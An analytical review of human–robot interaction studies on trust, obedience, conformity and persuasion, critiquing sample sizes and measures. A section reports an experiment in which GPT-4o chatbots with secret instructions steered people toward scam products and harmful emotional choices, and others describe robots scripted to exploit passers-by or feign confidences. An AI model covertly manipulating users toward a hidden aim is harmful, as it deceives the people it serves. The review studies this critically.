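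We learn more from the reasons people gave for following the robot in a fire than from the percentages. One person didn't know where else to go and wrote that "my only option is to follow." Another would rather bet that the robot belonged to the organisation than stay in a fire. Weerawardhana and colleagues draw on John Lee and Katrina See's older account of trust in automation, in which an act shows trust only if the person feels at risk and has a choice. People felt at risk in the fire but saw no real choice, and they saw little risk in the cable request, which they could have refused. Only the request for identification met both conditions, and most people refused it.

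That result is a serious problem for the usual reading of the evacuation experiment. The researchers chose a fire because the stakes are high, but high stakes also make almost any guide better than none. The 26 people in Georgia may still have trusted the robot, since they were a different group in a far more vivid situation, but their behaviour can't settle whether they did.

Some participants also invented a purpose for the robot. One assumed that it was asking for identification to check that visitors were supposed to be in the office, although it had not said so. Weerawardhana and colleagues suspect that people made up such stories to justify what they wanted to do or had already decided. If this happens with real robots, asking people afterwards why they complied may not reveal their actual reasons.

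### Orange juice and unopened letters

A year before the evacuation study, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, tested a robot in a calmer setting, where people had more time to think than in a fire. Forty people each spent time with a home companion robot called Sunflower in a house that the University of Hertfordshire keeps for robot research. The robot worked properly for some of them and behaved erratically for others. It then made some odd requests, asking them to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant pot, and log into a password-protected laptop.

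People who had the faulty robot rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they did what it asked about as often as the others. The request itself mattered more, especially whether they could undo its effects.

The University of Hertfordshire's press release *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* gives the compliance rate as 89.4 per cent of participants and concludes that the vast majority of people will "blindly follow" a robot. The figure can't be a count of participants, because 89.4 per cent of forty is not a whole number. It looks like an average across the requests. Only 27 of the forty poured the juice into the soil. The other 13 may have declined because the juice couldn't be recovered, whereas letters can be taken back out of the bin.

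Later writers disagree about what happened with the laptop. Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, write that nobody in the Hertfordshire study breached digital privacy. Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, in *Overtrusting robots*, a review of research on excessive trust, write that people complied even when doing so leaked information. The second account fits the average of near 90 per cent better, since that figure would be hard to reach if everyone had refused one of the requests.

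In this experiment, what people thought of the robot did not match what they did for it. If people comply equally with a robot they trust and one they don't, compliance is a poor measure of trust. The participants must have had other reasons to comply. They were guests in a house full of researchers, and the letters, the plant and the laptop belonged to the people running the study. They could fairly assume that somebody had thought about the consequences and that refusing would spoil the experiment. Maha Salem, who led the study, was surprised that so few people questioned what they were doing. But they may have questioned whether the requests were real, decided that they weren't, and gone along with them.

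### A robot at the dormitory door

Booth and colleagues avoided some of this difficulty by not telling people they were in an experiment. On several evenings in March 2016, they placed a small wheeled robot at the entrance to one of two Harvard dormitories. Residents had to swipe a card to get in, and signs told them not to let strangers follow them in. Less than a week earlier, all students had received an email about thieves who got in that way. When someone approached, the robot said, "Hello! Would you let me in?" A hidden operator drove it and chose its replies from a short list. The robot carried a camera and could not prove it was allowed inside.

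The study covered 108 people in 72 encounters. Three of the 16 people who were alone let the robot in. When it was inside and asked to be let out, four of ten helped, but with so few people this difference could be due to chance. Ten of 14 groups let the robot in.

Then the researchers disguised the robot as a delivery robot from an invented company, Robot Grub, with a box of cookies on top. Of 21 people who were alone, 16 opened the door. Almost everyone believed it was delivering cookies, whereas people who had met the plain robot often said they couldn't tell what it was for.

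In 15 of the encounters, somebody mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they let it through. These figures may overstate how often people knowingly took the risk, because the researchers counted both remarks made during the encounter and answers to a later interview about people's concerns. Some people may not have thought of a bomb until after they had held the door. The statistical link between mentioning a bomb and helping was also weak. Booth and colleagues suggest that each person may have expected someone else to deal with the danger, as bystanders often do.

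The researchers call the result overtrust, which they define as a belief that the robot will not deceive anyone or put anyone at risk. By that definition, a student who thinks the robot could be a bomb does not overtrust it, even if she holds the door. The researchers avoid this problem by counting every successful entry as overtrust, but then the word no longer describes what people believed. One participant told them she had helped only so that she could post the video on Snapchat. Trust did play some part, since people who said they trusted autonomous systems in general were somewhat more likely to help.

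The researchers didn't test how students would respond to a human stranger, but they mention a 1999 inspection of American airports in which undercover agents tried to follow employees into restricted areas and succeeded in 71 of 75 attempts. The comparison is loose, given the date and the difference between an airport and a dormitory. Still, a robot without a disguise got in far less often when it approached a lone student than those agents did, so the study doesn't show that people are more careless with robots than with one another. It does show that a simple disguise can change what people do. Someone who lets in a robot because it carries a cookie box has, in a sense, consented to a delivery, but the robot's operator may have a different purpose.

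### "Please continue"

None of these people had told the robot no. To see what would happen when someone did, Derek Cormier and colleagues at the University of Manitoba modelled a study on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s. *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, published in 2013, describes how they used a boring task instead of electric shocks. Participants, who knew they could leave, renamed files one after another on a computer for up to 80 minutes.

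Half of the participants worked under a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat. The other half worked under a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice, which the researchers introduced as having advanced artificial intelligence. The researchers explain in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014) that when a participant tried to quit, the actor or robot said, "Please continue. We need more data." If the participant persisted, the demands became firmer, up to "The experiment requires that you continue." Beyond a certain point, the researchers ended the session.

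With the human in charge, 86 per cent of participants kept going to the end, compared with 46 per cent with the robot in charge. These percentages are consistent with 12 people out of 14 and 6 out of 13, so a few different decisions would have changed them substantially. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* reports that participants argued with the robot and tried to avoid the work, but many still carried on, often reluctantly.

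This experiment is the closest of these to a test of obedience in the narrow sense. The task and the demands were the same whether a human or a robot gave them, and participants obeyed the human nearly twice as much. It is harder to say how much of the 46 per cent was due to the robot itself. Finding out would require a third group who read the same sentences on a plain screen.

The Manitoba team had doubts about this too. UM Today, the university's news service, quotes them as observing that people may assume a robot is malfunctioning when it asks for something unusual, and that they may attribute its authority to a person. A participant would count as having obeyed the robot even if she thought it was stuck and couldn't process an objection, and just kept renaming files until a human turned up. She would also count as obedient if she saw the robot as a messenger for the scientists down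 the hall.

The group went on to run a series of such experiments, reported together in *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016). They compared the robot with a human, a remotely controlled robot, and robots with different bodies. About half the participants continued at a robot's direction after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body or of whether people thought it was acting on its own, and they suggest that whether people see it as an authority may matter more. Small experiments can easily miss an effect, but if the result holds, people were mostly responding to the role of experimenter, which a university had given the robot.

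People also sometimes comply when a robot pleads. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots* describes an experiment in which people finished some tasks with a Nao robot and then had to switch it off. For 43 of them, the robot said it was afraid of the dark and begged them not to. Thirteen left it on. Most still switched it off, but these thirty took about twice as long as people whose robot had kept quiet. The robot had very little authority, and its pleas resemble a needy care doll's requests more than the orders in Milgram's laboratory.

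### Disagreeing with a group of robots

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but the other people in the room, who were secretly working for him, all gave the same wrong answer, and participants often went along. Psychologists call it *normative* influence when people conform to fit in, and *informational* influence when they conform because they think the others may know better. A robot could have either kind of influence, though it seems odd to worry about a robot's disapproval.

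Bernotat, Jirak and colleagues (2023), in *Asch Meets HRI*, summarise the attempts to repeat Asch's experiment with robots. Jürgen Brandstetter and colleagues made the first attempt in 2014. Their participants judged lines and formed the past tense of verbs alongside either humans or Nao robots, and they conformed to the humans but not to the robots.

Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, got the same result with adults. Sixty adults judged lines alone, with three human peers or with three Nao robots, and in two of every three tests the peers, whether human or robot, all gave the same wrong answer, according to Gizmodo. The adults often gave in to the humans but resisted the robots. Children aged seven to nine made more mistakes with the robots than alone, and 74 per cent of their wrong answers with the robots matched the robots' answer.

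The study didn't test children with human peers, so we don't know whether they would have followed three other children more or less often than they followed the robots. But the children could see the lines and had answered well on their own, so this is some of the clearest evidence that robots can lead people away from a judgement they are able to make. A child can't give informed consent to that influence, and a parent who agrees to a classroom robot may be considering only what it will teach, such as spelling.

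Two later studies, however, found that adults sometimes conform to robots. Joel Elson and colleagues (2022) had 119 young adults judge lines online, in what looked like a video call with seven Naos. Just over half did not conform, compared with about a quarter in Asch's experiment, and those who did conform did so mainly in the first half of the session. Xin Qin and colleagues (2022) found that adults tended to conform to a single Nao. Adults still seem to resist robots more than they resist people.

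Adults conform more readily when the right answer is unclear. Nicole Salomons and colleagues used a task from the board game Dixit that has no objectively right answer, and had each participant play alongside three small MyKeepon robots. People changed their answers towards the robots' much more often when the robots answered first. Once the robots lost credibility, people stopped conforming.

Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021), in *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers*, reviewed earlier work and concluded that people typically conform to robots only if they are unsure what to do. Their own experiment measured how far people deferred. Each of 75 people estimated a length on a touch screen, saw a partner's estimate, and then gave a final answer anywhere between the two. A third thought the partner was another person, a third a computer, and a third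 iCub, a childlike humanoid robot. The same algorithm produced all the partners' estimates, which were fairly accurate, but participants received no feedback that would have shown this.

People moved further towards the robot's estimates than towards those of the human or the computer, though the difference shrank as the session went on. Zonca and colleagues conclude that people begin with a high opinion of robots' competence, and that they use a robot's answers as information rather than to please it. But only the people in the robot group met their partner beforehand, so a friendly introduction might explain some of the effect.

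These findings suggest that adults are fairly sensible. They mostly ignore robots that are plainly wrong, listen when they need help, and stop listening when a robot proves unreliable. But a sensible person can still defer to a robot that is wrong when she is unsure herself. Someone who can't remember whether she has taken her morning tablet is in that position, and may be in it every day.

### Presenting the robot as the boss

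Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat of the University of Toronto found that giving a robot more authority made it less persuasive. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people obey robots because they see them as authorities. The researchers had 32 adults do memory tasks and puzzles with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Each participant gave an answer, heard a suggestion from Pepper and then gave a final answer. For half of them, Pepper ran the experiment alone. It called them in, told them to shut the door and gave the instructions, while Saunderson watched through a camera. For the rest, Saunderson ran the experiment and introduced Pepper as a helper.

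Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that the robot Pepper persuaded people about 60 per cent of the time when it acted as a helper, with no difference between men and women. When it was in charge, it persuaded women about 45 per cent of the time and men about 25 per cent. Saunderson thinks people didn't accept it as a legitimate authority because they had nothing in common and no history with it. More speculatively, he suggests that the men felt threatened by a robot with authority over them.

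Each condition had 16 people, so the figures for men and women must come from very small groups. The two conditions also differed in more than the robot's rank. When Pepper was a helper, a human scientist had just vouched for it, and when it was in charge, people walked into a room and looked around for the human. The higher figure for the helper might partly reflect trust in Saunderson. That would agree with what Cameron and colleagues say about deployers, and with the effect of a fire marshal or security guard in Weerawardhana and colleagues' study.

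*Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) briefly reviews other experiments on authority, which had varied results. In one, by Catherine Sembroski and colleagues, people were more likely to comply with a robot when they thought it had more authority than the experimenter. Yoyo Hou and colleagues put each participant in a team with a human and a robot, and whichever of the two had authority had more influence. Jois and Wagner found that people were less likely to comply when a robot handed out punishments, and might not accept that it had any right to punish. Aroyo and colleagues describe a study in which a very humanlike robot got people to break established rules by making morally questionable requests.

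The source of a robot's authority may explain why at least some of these results differ. People may accept a rank that an organisation has given to a robot but resent a robot that simply starts giving orders. But the experiments differ in their tasks, robots and measures, so this is only a guess. None of them supports a general rule that people submit to robots with authority, and Saunderson and Nejat's result counts directly against one.

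### Newer experiments, and longer ones

Recent studies have better measures of deference. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI: "Pay Attention to Me and I'll Trust You Even if You are Wrong"* (2025), people solved visual puzzles while a robot made recommendations, five of which were wrong. The researchers varied how competent and how attentive the robot was, and counted how often participants chose the answer it had wrongly recommended. This count is more informative than the total number of mistakes, because people also get hard puzzles wrong without help.

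*A Matter of Height* (2025) reduces the pressure that people feel to cooperate during an experiment. After participants did a computer task, the experimenters told them the study was over. While they waited for their credits, a robot brought in a tablet and invited them to fill in a 300-question questionnaire. They could stop whenever they liked, and the researchers measured compliance by how many questions they answered. The study tested whether a tall robot would get more answers than a short one, but the same method would suit almost any study of compliance. It doesn't remove the pressure completely, since a student waiting in a laboratory for course credit may still want to be helpful.

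These are still single encounters with an unfamiliar robot. In a first encounter, people may comply out of curiosity, and they have had no chance to learn what happens if they refuse. At home, the novelty wears off and people find out what the robot gets wrong. The experiments by Zonca, Elson and Salomons suggest that this could make people defer less, because conformity faded within a single session or stopped when the robots lost credibility. But none of those sessions gave people time to form a habit or become fond of the robot, the two things Gladden and Jones would expect to matter most.

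Longer studies are rare and have mostly been about other questions. Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2015), in *Integrating Constrained Experiments in Long-Term Human–Robot Interaction*, had 12 people visit the Hertfordshire robot house over eight weeks and use the Sunflower robot. They studied how robots might affect everyday tasks, not whether people came to accept Sunflower's judgement over their own. No published experiment appears to have followed people living with a social robot at home for months to see whether they defer to it when they have reason to reject its advice.

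## What makes a robot persuasive or charismatic?

Most of the robots in these experiments made a request or gave an answer but did little to win people over. Other researchers keep the request the same and vary the robot's voice, its height or the story it tells about itself. If people then behave differently, the change in the robot is probably the reason, because a wish to please the experimenter would affect both versions equally. Gladden's argument depends on robots being able to attract followers, so it needs results of this kind.

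### A voice like Steve Jobs's

Prosody is the pitch, speed, loudness and pauses of speech, as opposed to its words. *Speech Melody Matters* (Fischer, Niebuhr and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a robot could use the prosody of a charismatic speaker. Niebuhr's earlier analyses of keynote speeches had placed Steve Jobs at one end of a scale of charismatic speech and Mark Zuckerberg at the other, with speakers such as Oprah Winfrey in between. A follow-up, *Robots for Foreign Language Learning* (Fischer and colleagues, 2021), lists some of the averages from those analyses.

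| Feature | Jobs | Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| Average pitch above a 100 Hz baseline | 8.8 semitones | 5.4 semitones |
| Pitch range | 22.9 semitones | 12.1 semitones |
| Emphatic accents per minute | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| High-pitched accents per minute | 17.2 | 13.8 |
| Average silent pause | 0.2 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Syllables per second | 4.4 | 5.9 |

A semitone is the step from one piano key to the next, so Jobs's voice ranged across almost two octaves and Zuckerberg's across one. Jobs also spoke slightly louder and hesitated less.

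For the 2020 experiments, the researchers took the synthetic voice of a middle-aged American man and adjusted its prosody towards that of Jobs or Zuckerberg. They didn't change the voice quality, so the robots didn't sound like either man. They changed many features at once because two earlier teams had varied only pitch and found no effect on persuasion. The synthesiser couldn't copy Zuckerberg's clipped syllables and stumbles, so they stretched some syllables in his version instead. This left the Jobs version faster, although the real Jobs spoke more slowly than Zuckerberg.

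In the first study, 209 people watched a video of a small humanoid robot that asked them, as a favour, to fill in the longer of two questionnaires. Seventy-nine per cent chose the longer one when the robot spoke with the Jobs prosody, and 72 per cent did when it spoke with the Zuckerberg prosody. This difference could easily be due to chance.

In the second study, 15 people planned an imaginary trip to Paris with two Keepons, one using each speaking style. At each of seven stops, the robots recommended two very similar sights. People followed the Jobs robot 59 per cent of the time, or at about four of the seven stops, compared with three for the other robot. The researchers report this as statistically significant, with a probability of 0.043 that chance alone would produce such a difference. But their test value, 2.11 with 14 degrees of freedom, corresponds to a probability of about 0.053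 on the usual two-sided test, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

In the third study, a large service robot called Care-O-bot lectured 31 students about healthy living and offered to take their blood pressure. All of them accepted, whichever voice they heard, although the robot had no working sensor. Everyone who went on to another experiment two floors up took the stairs. The groups differed only in their choice of snacks afterwards, when 44 per cent of those who had heard the Jobs version took fruit rather than sweets, compared with 33 per cent of the others. This difference could also be chance. The results of the first and third studies are statistically significant only when the researchers pool them and test for an effect in the direction they expected.

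The voice affected people's impressions much more consistently than their behavior. In all three studies, listeners rated the Jobs robot as more enthusiastic, charming and passionate. They did not rate it as significantly more persuasive or convincing in any of the three. The evidence that the voice changed what people did is weak, and the changes were small.

### Better work from the same instructions

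The 2021 follow-up found a larger effect on a different kind of behaviour. Forty Danish students watched a short video in which a Keepon explained the task, then recorded three English questions, following drawings of the correct speech melody. Danish questions don't rise at the end as many English ones do, so the task was hard for them. The students who had heard the Jobs prosody made 45 errors out of a possible 180, compared with 70 for the others. The statistical test treated all 360 opportunities for error as independent, although each student accounted for nine of them, so the result is less certain than it looks. Niebuhr, the expert who marked the recordings, also co-founded a company that makes tools for training public speakers.

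Fucinato and colleagues (2023), in *Charismatic speech features in robot instructions enhance team creativity*, tested a charismatic robot voice on groups. A hundred students joined what their teachers had announced as an online creativity workshop. In teams of three or four, they watched a video of a robot explaining the task, wrote down what a photograph of a beach made them think of, and used those associations to invent a new chocolate product. The researchers varied only a few features of the robot's voice. The charismatic version had a slightly higher pitch, a wider pitch range, four or five emphatic accents a minute, and a resonance that made the robot sound as if it were smiling.

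Teams with that version scored 26.6 for originality against 18.4, and 10.0 for elaboration (the amount of detail in their ideas) against 7.3. They did not produce significantly more ideas or more varied ones. The ideas came from only thirty teams, but the analysis appears to count individual students, so here too the published figures understate the uncertainty.

In both experiments, a charismatic voice seems to have helped people do something they had already agreed to do. A student in a creativity workshop presumably wants original ideas, and the robot expressed no opinion about chocolate that she could defer to. Fucinato and colleagues suggest that a lively voice raises listeners' energy and attention. If so, it would also work for a robot used for worse aims, since the voice is separate from the message.

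Oddly, teams whose robot had the flatter voice felt more resilient during the task and were more inclined to think the robot would understand how they reasoned. Fucinato and colleagues speculate that a team may pull together more when its leader is dull.

### Being in the room

People generally expect a physical robot to have more influence than a picture of one. Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues tested this by having people move books around with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video link. People cooperated with both, but they were more likely to follow an odd request to put books in the rubbish when the robot was in the room.

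Teaching studies have found less benefit from a robot's physical presence. *Robots for Foreign Language Learning* reviews several, including one by Paul Vogt and colleagues in which 194 children aged five and six learned English words. The children learned no more with a robot than with a tablet, and the robot's gestures made no difference. Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues found that a robot was no better than a computer simulation at teaching adults a language. These results don't contradict Bainbridge's, since refusing someone face to face is more socially awkward than failing to learn a word. A body may add social pressure without making the robot any better at its job.

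A robot can exert some of this pressure without a face or a voice. The questionnaire experiment in *A Matter of Height* used a wheeled service table that communicated only through its movements and text on a tablet. The researchers built it from stackable modules and compared a 95-centimetre version with a 132-centimetre one. They thought the taller one might do better because people tend to see tall people as more competent and persuasive.

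People answered more questions for the short robot than for the tall one, 133 on average compared with 81. The form let them stop after every 25 questions, so the difference is about two more pages of work. With 44 participants, it only just reaches significance. About as many people picked up the tablet from the short robot (17 of 22) as from the tall one (15 of 22). People also felt less uncomfortable with the short robot, and more of them used words such as "cute" to describe it.

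The researchers suggest that people comply with humans who are powerful but with robots that are pleasant. That would fit Saunderson and Nejat's finding that Pepper was more persuasive as a helper than as the boss. The researchers also wonder whether the short robot seemed vulnerable or childlike, though nothing in the interviews supported this. Height may work differently when a human is visibly in control. Irene Rae and colleagues studied telepresence robots, which show a remote person's face on a screen, and found that the remote person had less authority when the robot was shorter than the participant.

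Nobody in the height experiment mentioned the robot's height as a reason for helping. Participants said they wanted to be useful or were curious. These explanations may be true, but they can't account for the difference between the groups. Each participant saw only one robot, so none of them could have noticed that difference. A care-robot user also sees only one version of her robot, so she can't tell whether she would have refused a different one.

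### Faces and feelings

Emotional displays can also increase compliance. *A Matter of Height* summarises an experiment by Lilia Moshkina in which people left a building earlier and faster when the robot asking them to evacuate seemed nervous and afraid. Paul Wills and colleagues found that people were more willing to donate to charity when a robot looked at them and changed its expression in socially appropriate ways than when it ignored its surroundings.

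Shaun Macdonald of the University of Glasgow says designers have so far chosen the looks of robot pets mostly by guesswork. Macdonald and Josh Yip ran a more systematic test, in which, Robohub reports, 24 volunteers wore augmented-reality headsets that gave Qoobo, a furry robot cushion, different faces and voices. The volunteers liked animal faces and sounds, which suited its furry body, and ranked anime-style faces just as highly. They said that being able to read the robot's emotions was very important, but it had little influence on which designs they preferred.

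The Glasgow team measured appeal and empathy, not compliance, so we don't know whether an anime face would make people more likely to do what a robot asks. But the height experiment makes it plausible that an appealing robot would get more help. The volunteers also misjudged their own preferences, which suggests that asking users what they want from a robot will not fully reveal what draws them to it.

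### A story to suit the listener

A robot can also change what it says for each person. In *Good Robot Design or Machiavellian?* (Sanoubari, Seo and colleagues, 2019), a robot asked passers-by for help in a public place. It got more help when it used a little knowledge of their cultural background to adapt its approach.

The adaptation hardly benefited the people who helped, while the robot stood to gain free labour. Sanoubari and colleagues asked other roboticists whether this was "simply good robot design" or manipulation. The title of Sanoubari's thesis on the work, *A Machiavellian robot in the wild, exploiting the culture of passersby*, is less neutral. Human fundraisers and salespeople make similar adjustments, but a passer-by who seems to have something in common with a stranger usually assumes the similarity is real. A robot has no cultural background, so whatever it seemed to share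 with its helpers was scripted.

Robots that seem to confide in people raise a similar problem. People tend to answer one disclosure with another, even when the first comes from a desktop computer. In a 2000 study by Youngme Moon, participants revealed more about themselves if the computer had first "revealed" something about its own hardware. A social robot can do this much more convincingly by telling its user a secret or admitting to a fear. The robot's secret is made up, so telling it carries no risk, but the user may be giving real information to the company or town hall that receives the recordings. If she confides in the robot because it seemed to confide in her, the programmer who chose its script has influenced how much she reveals.

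### When the robot writes its own lines

All of these robots followed scripts, so a researcher could check every sentence in advance. A robot run by a large language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, composes its sentences as it goes. *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots* (Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for such robots and tries it on 12 people.

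Each of the 12 participants sat with a Pepper robot running GPT-4 Turbo and divided 100 Swiss francs among three invented charities, then 20 lessons among school subjects, then 400 grams of food among the parts of a meal. After each decision, Pepper argued for the option that had received the least, and the participant could question it before deciding again. Participants moved towards Pepper's suggestion in 22 of 36 attempts, most often over food (9 of 12).

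Pepper gave a short reason, asked for a small change, such as another 10 francs for one charity, and complimented people whether or not they agreed with it. One participant followed all three of its suggestions but said it was not persuasive at all. Pepper didn't always follow the researchers' instructions. Twice it didn't press its case when it was supposed to, and once it kept pressing after two clear refusals. All 12 participants thought it would be more persuasive if it knew more about them personally.

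We can learn little about robots from the 61 per cent success rate because so few people took part and there was no comparison group. Nobody read the same arguments on a screen or heard them from a person, and some people might have adjusted their answers if simply asked to think again. The changes were small and no real money was involved. Vonschallen and colleagues present the experiment as a pilot and draw no statistical conclusions from it. They also cite work by Callie Kim and colleagues, who found that a robot using a language model engaged people better than a voice or text assistant did, but this doesn't show that the robot was more persuasive.

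The same group has since proposed the Knowledge-based Persuasion Model, a theory of how such systems persuade (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026, *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*). It starts from the fact that nobody can fully predict what a language model will say, though researchers can control the information it has. The theory divides this information into three kinds: *self-knowledge*, about the system's own role and personality; *user-knowledge*, about the person; and *context-knowledge*, about the topic and the surroundings. This information shapes what the system says and how. The person then judges both the message and the speaker, and these judgements determine whether she changes her mind or her behaviour.

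The first test of the model was an online experiment with 113 people, in which a text chatbot rather than a robot gave advice on fitness, nutrition and investment. The chatbot was more persuasive when it had information about the user or detailed information about the topic. Giving it an assertive, outgoing personality had no significant effect, though this part of the experiment was weaker. Without enough information about the topic, the chatbot sometimes made up its recommendations.

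If the same holds for robots, the information a robot has about its user may matter more than its charm. A home robot is well placed to collect this information, because it hears its owner every day and may record when she sleeps, eats and feels low. The information that helps it choose a good moment to remind her to take her tablets would also help it persuade her of other things.

### A chatbot with a hidden aim

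*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a system has a goal other than helping the user, again using text chatbots. The study gave 233 people short scenarios with four options each, one good and three harmful in different ways. Some people chose products such as a fitness tracker, where the harmful options included a probable scam and a cheap device with an expensive subscription. Others chose how to handle an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a close friend. People rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

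All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o and had each person's personality test scores. One version tried to help. A second had secret instructions to steer people to a particular harmful option, with imaginary points for success. A third had the same goal plus a list of manipulation techniques from psychology, such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

| Chatbot | Moved to a harmful option, financial | Moved to a harmful option, emotional |
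|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28% or 36% | 13% |
| Hidden aim | 61% or 62% | 42% |
| Hidden aim and techniques | 60% | 42% |

Two cells have two figures because Sabour and colleagues give slightly different percentages in their summary and their results. By either set of figures, both manipulative chatbots did a good deal of harm, and giving the model a list of techniques made almost no difference. Once it was given a reason to influence people, the model could do so without the list.

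Most people still found the manipulative chatbots helpful. In the financial scenarios, 13 per cent of those who talked to the second version volunteered that it seemed to have a motive of its own, and 29 per cent did so with the third. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 8 and 10 per cent. Sabour and colleagues didn't ask about motives directly, so more people may have been suspicious without saying so. Still, the techniques seem to have made the chatbot's manipulation easier to detect without making it more effective.

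The finding about hidden aims probably carries over to robots, because a robot can run the same model with the same instructions, also hidden from its owner. The percentages don't carry over, because the choices were hypothetical, so nobody lost money by following bad advice, and the products had no brand names or familiar reviews that might have made people wary. Each person also had only one conversation per scenario, whereas a robot may talk to its owner for years. A speaking robot gives people less chance to go back over an argument and spot its flaws. However, speech is slow and error-prone. In the Pepper pilot, the system misheard some part of 39 per cent of what people said to it.

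To protect people from distress, Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition. This was right, but it left out the kind of people for whom towns buy companion robots. Among the remaining participants, those with lower self-esteem tended to make more harmful financial choices. This gives some reason to think that lonely or depressed users would be easier to steer, though nobody has shown this with a robot.

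### When a charming robot makes mistakes

Most of these experiments ended before the robot could disappoint participants. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026), 50 men talked to Pepper long enough to see it make mistakes. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes the procedure. Half the men met a Pepper that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" as it listened, while the other half met a motionless Pepper with the same lines. A hidden operator ran both versions from a script.

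Each session lasted about two and a half hours and had three rounds. In every round, the man chatted with Pepper about subjects such as travel or food, picked an item to take to a desert island, and ranked five paintings. Pepper argued for a different item and criticised his ranking, and he could change his mind. Pepper behaved well in the first two rounds, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, asked him to repeat himself and gave illogical reasons for its choices.

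Pepper's influence on the men's decisions fell by more than half in the third round, and their reported trust fell sharply with both versions. The men had engaged more with the expressive robot, but its mistakes were also more damaging. With that version, the loss of trust affected their decisions, and activity rose in parts of the brain people use to think about other minds. The men seem to have treated the expressive robot's errors more like bad manners and the motionless robot's as glitches.

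Levels of oxytocin, a hormone that usually rises between friends and lovers, went up when the robot made errors. Topoglu and colleagues think the hormone was acting as a kind of alarm. Their proposed chain from brain to hormone to trust to behaviour comes from exploratory analyses, so it needs a fresh test. The errors also came last in the main procedure, when the men may have been tired of Pepper anyway. The team reports that a check with a different order gave limited support for the same pattern. Two of the researchers, Ayaz and de Visser (2026), say they still need to test women, other cultures and other robots, and to find out whether a robot can regain trust by apologising.

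These results differ from those of Salem and colleagues, whose participants did what a faulty robot asked about as often as they did for a working one. This may be because their robot, Sunflower, only made requests, which people could follow without believing anything it said. Pepper offered opinions on matters that the men had already considered, so its influence depended much more on whether they took it seriously. Errors may therefore reduce deference to a robot's opinions well before they reduce compliance with its requests.

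These results also count somewhat against the worry, drawn from Jones's account of trust, that fondness makes people explain mistakes away. The men who had the livelier company were, if anything, harder on the robot. But they had known it for less than three hours, and its mistakes were rude and obvious. A polite robot that gave fluent but wrong advice would not put people on guard in the same way, and someone who has lived with a robot for a year may be more forgiving. George Mason University, where Krueger works, quotes a warning that designers should calibrate trust in robots rather than maximise it. A company that sells companion robots has an obvious reason to maximise trust.

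### How far this is from Weber

Researchers who call these robots charismatic mean something much weaker than Weber did. Fischer and colleagues measured charisma by asking people how enthusiastic, charming, persuasive, boring, passionate, convincing and engaging the robot was. They took most of these adjectives from a study of charismatic human speech, but left out "intense", "angry" and "accusatory" as irrelevant to their robots. People might well look for those qualities in a prophet or a revolutionary. Fucinato and colleagues added "charismatic" to the list, but their two robots did not differ significantly on that rating.

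The behaviour in these experiments was also far from devotion. People visited one more imaginary sight in Paris, filled in a couple more pages of a questionnaire, or gave another 10 francs of pretend money to charity. Nobody gave up anything important for a robot or had to choose between the robot and a person they cared about. Participants were responding to an agreeable manner, much as customers respond to a good salesperson.

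Weber thought charismatic leaders had to keep proving themselves and lost their authority if they went too long without success. The expressive Pepper resembles them only in that respect. To find out whether a robot could have charisma in Weber's sense, researchers would have to look for people who make real sacrifices to follow a robot and who would not do the same for a different robot that gave the same advice. They are more likely to find such people among long-term owners of companion robots than among students who take part in studies for course credit.

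## Do people know they are responding to a machine?

In the long-term study that put a rabbit-shaped robot in the homes of people over fifty, one woman told the robot she couldn't talk for long because her son was coming. Sweeney quotes her: "I have got to give him my priority." She presumably knew the rabbit was a machine, since researchers had brought it, but she excused herself to it as she would to a neighbour.

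She may have responded automatically, because a friendly voice prompted her to be polite before she thought about what was speaking. In that case she hadn't agreed to the conversation, and knowing how the robot works might not help her resist responding. Or she may have been playing along, as people do with a puppet, in which case she had in a sense agreed to the conversation and could stop whenever she liked.

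### Polite to a computer

The automatic view owes most to *The Media Equation*, in which Reeves and Nass (1996) summed up 35 studies in the slogan that media equal real life. They argued that people treat computers and television much as they treat real people and places, without noticing it. Researchers often call this theory "computers are social actors" (CASA).

Reeves and Nass took findings about how people treat one another, replaced one of the people with a computer, and ran the studies again. For example, people are usually kinder about someone's work when that person asks for their opinion than when someone else asks. To test whether people extend the same courtesy to computers, Reeves and Nass invited 22 people to a laboratory. All of them used computers every day, and many wrote their own programs.

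Each participant sat at a computer that displayed only text and buttons. Participants read 20 facts about Americans, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and reported how much they already knew about each. The computer then gave them a test, scored it, and displayed a message saying that it had done a great job as a tutor. Half the participants then rated its performance on the same computer, and the other half answered the same questions on a computer across the room.

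People who rated a computer on that same computer gave it higher ratings on 20 of 22 adjectives than people who rated it on a second computer. Their answers also varied less, as we would expect if they were being polite instead of candid. Reeves and Nass got similar results when they replaced the second computer with a paper questionnaire, and when the computers spoke. Afterwards, every participant denied changing an answer to be polite to a computer.

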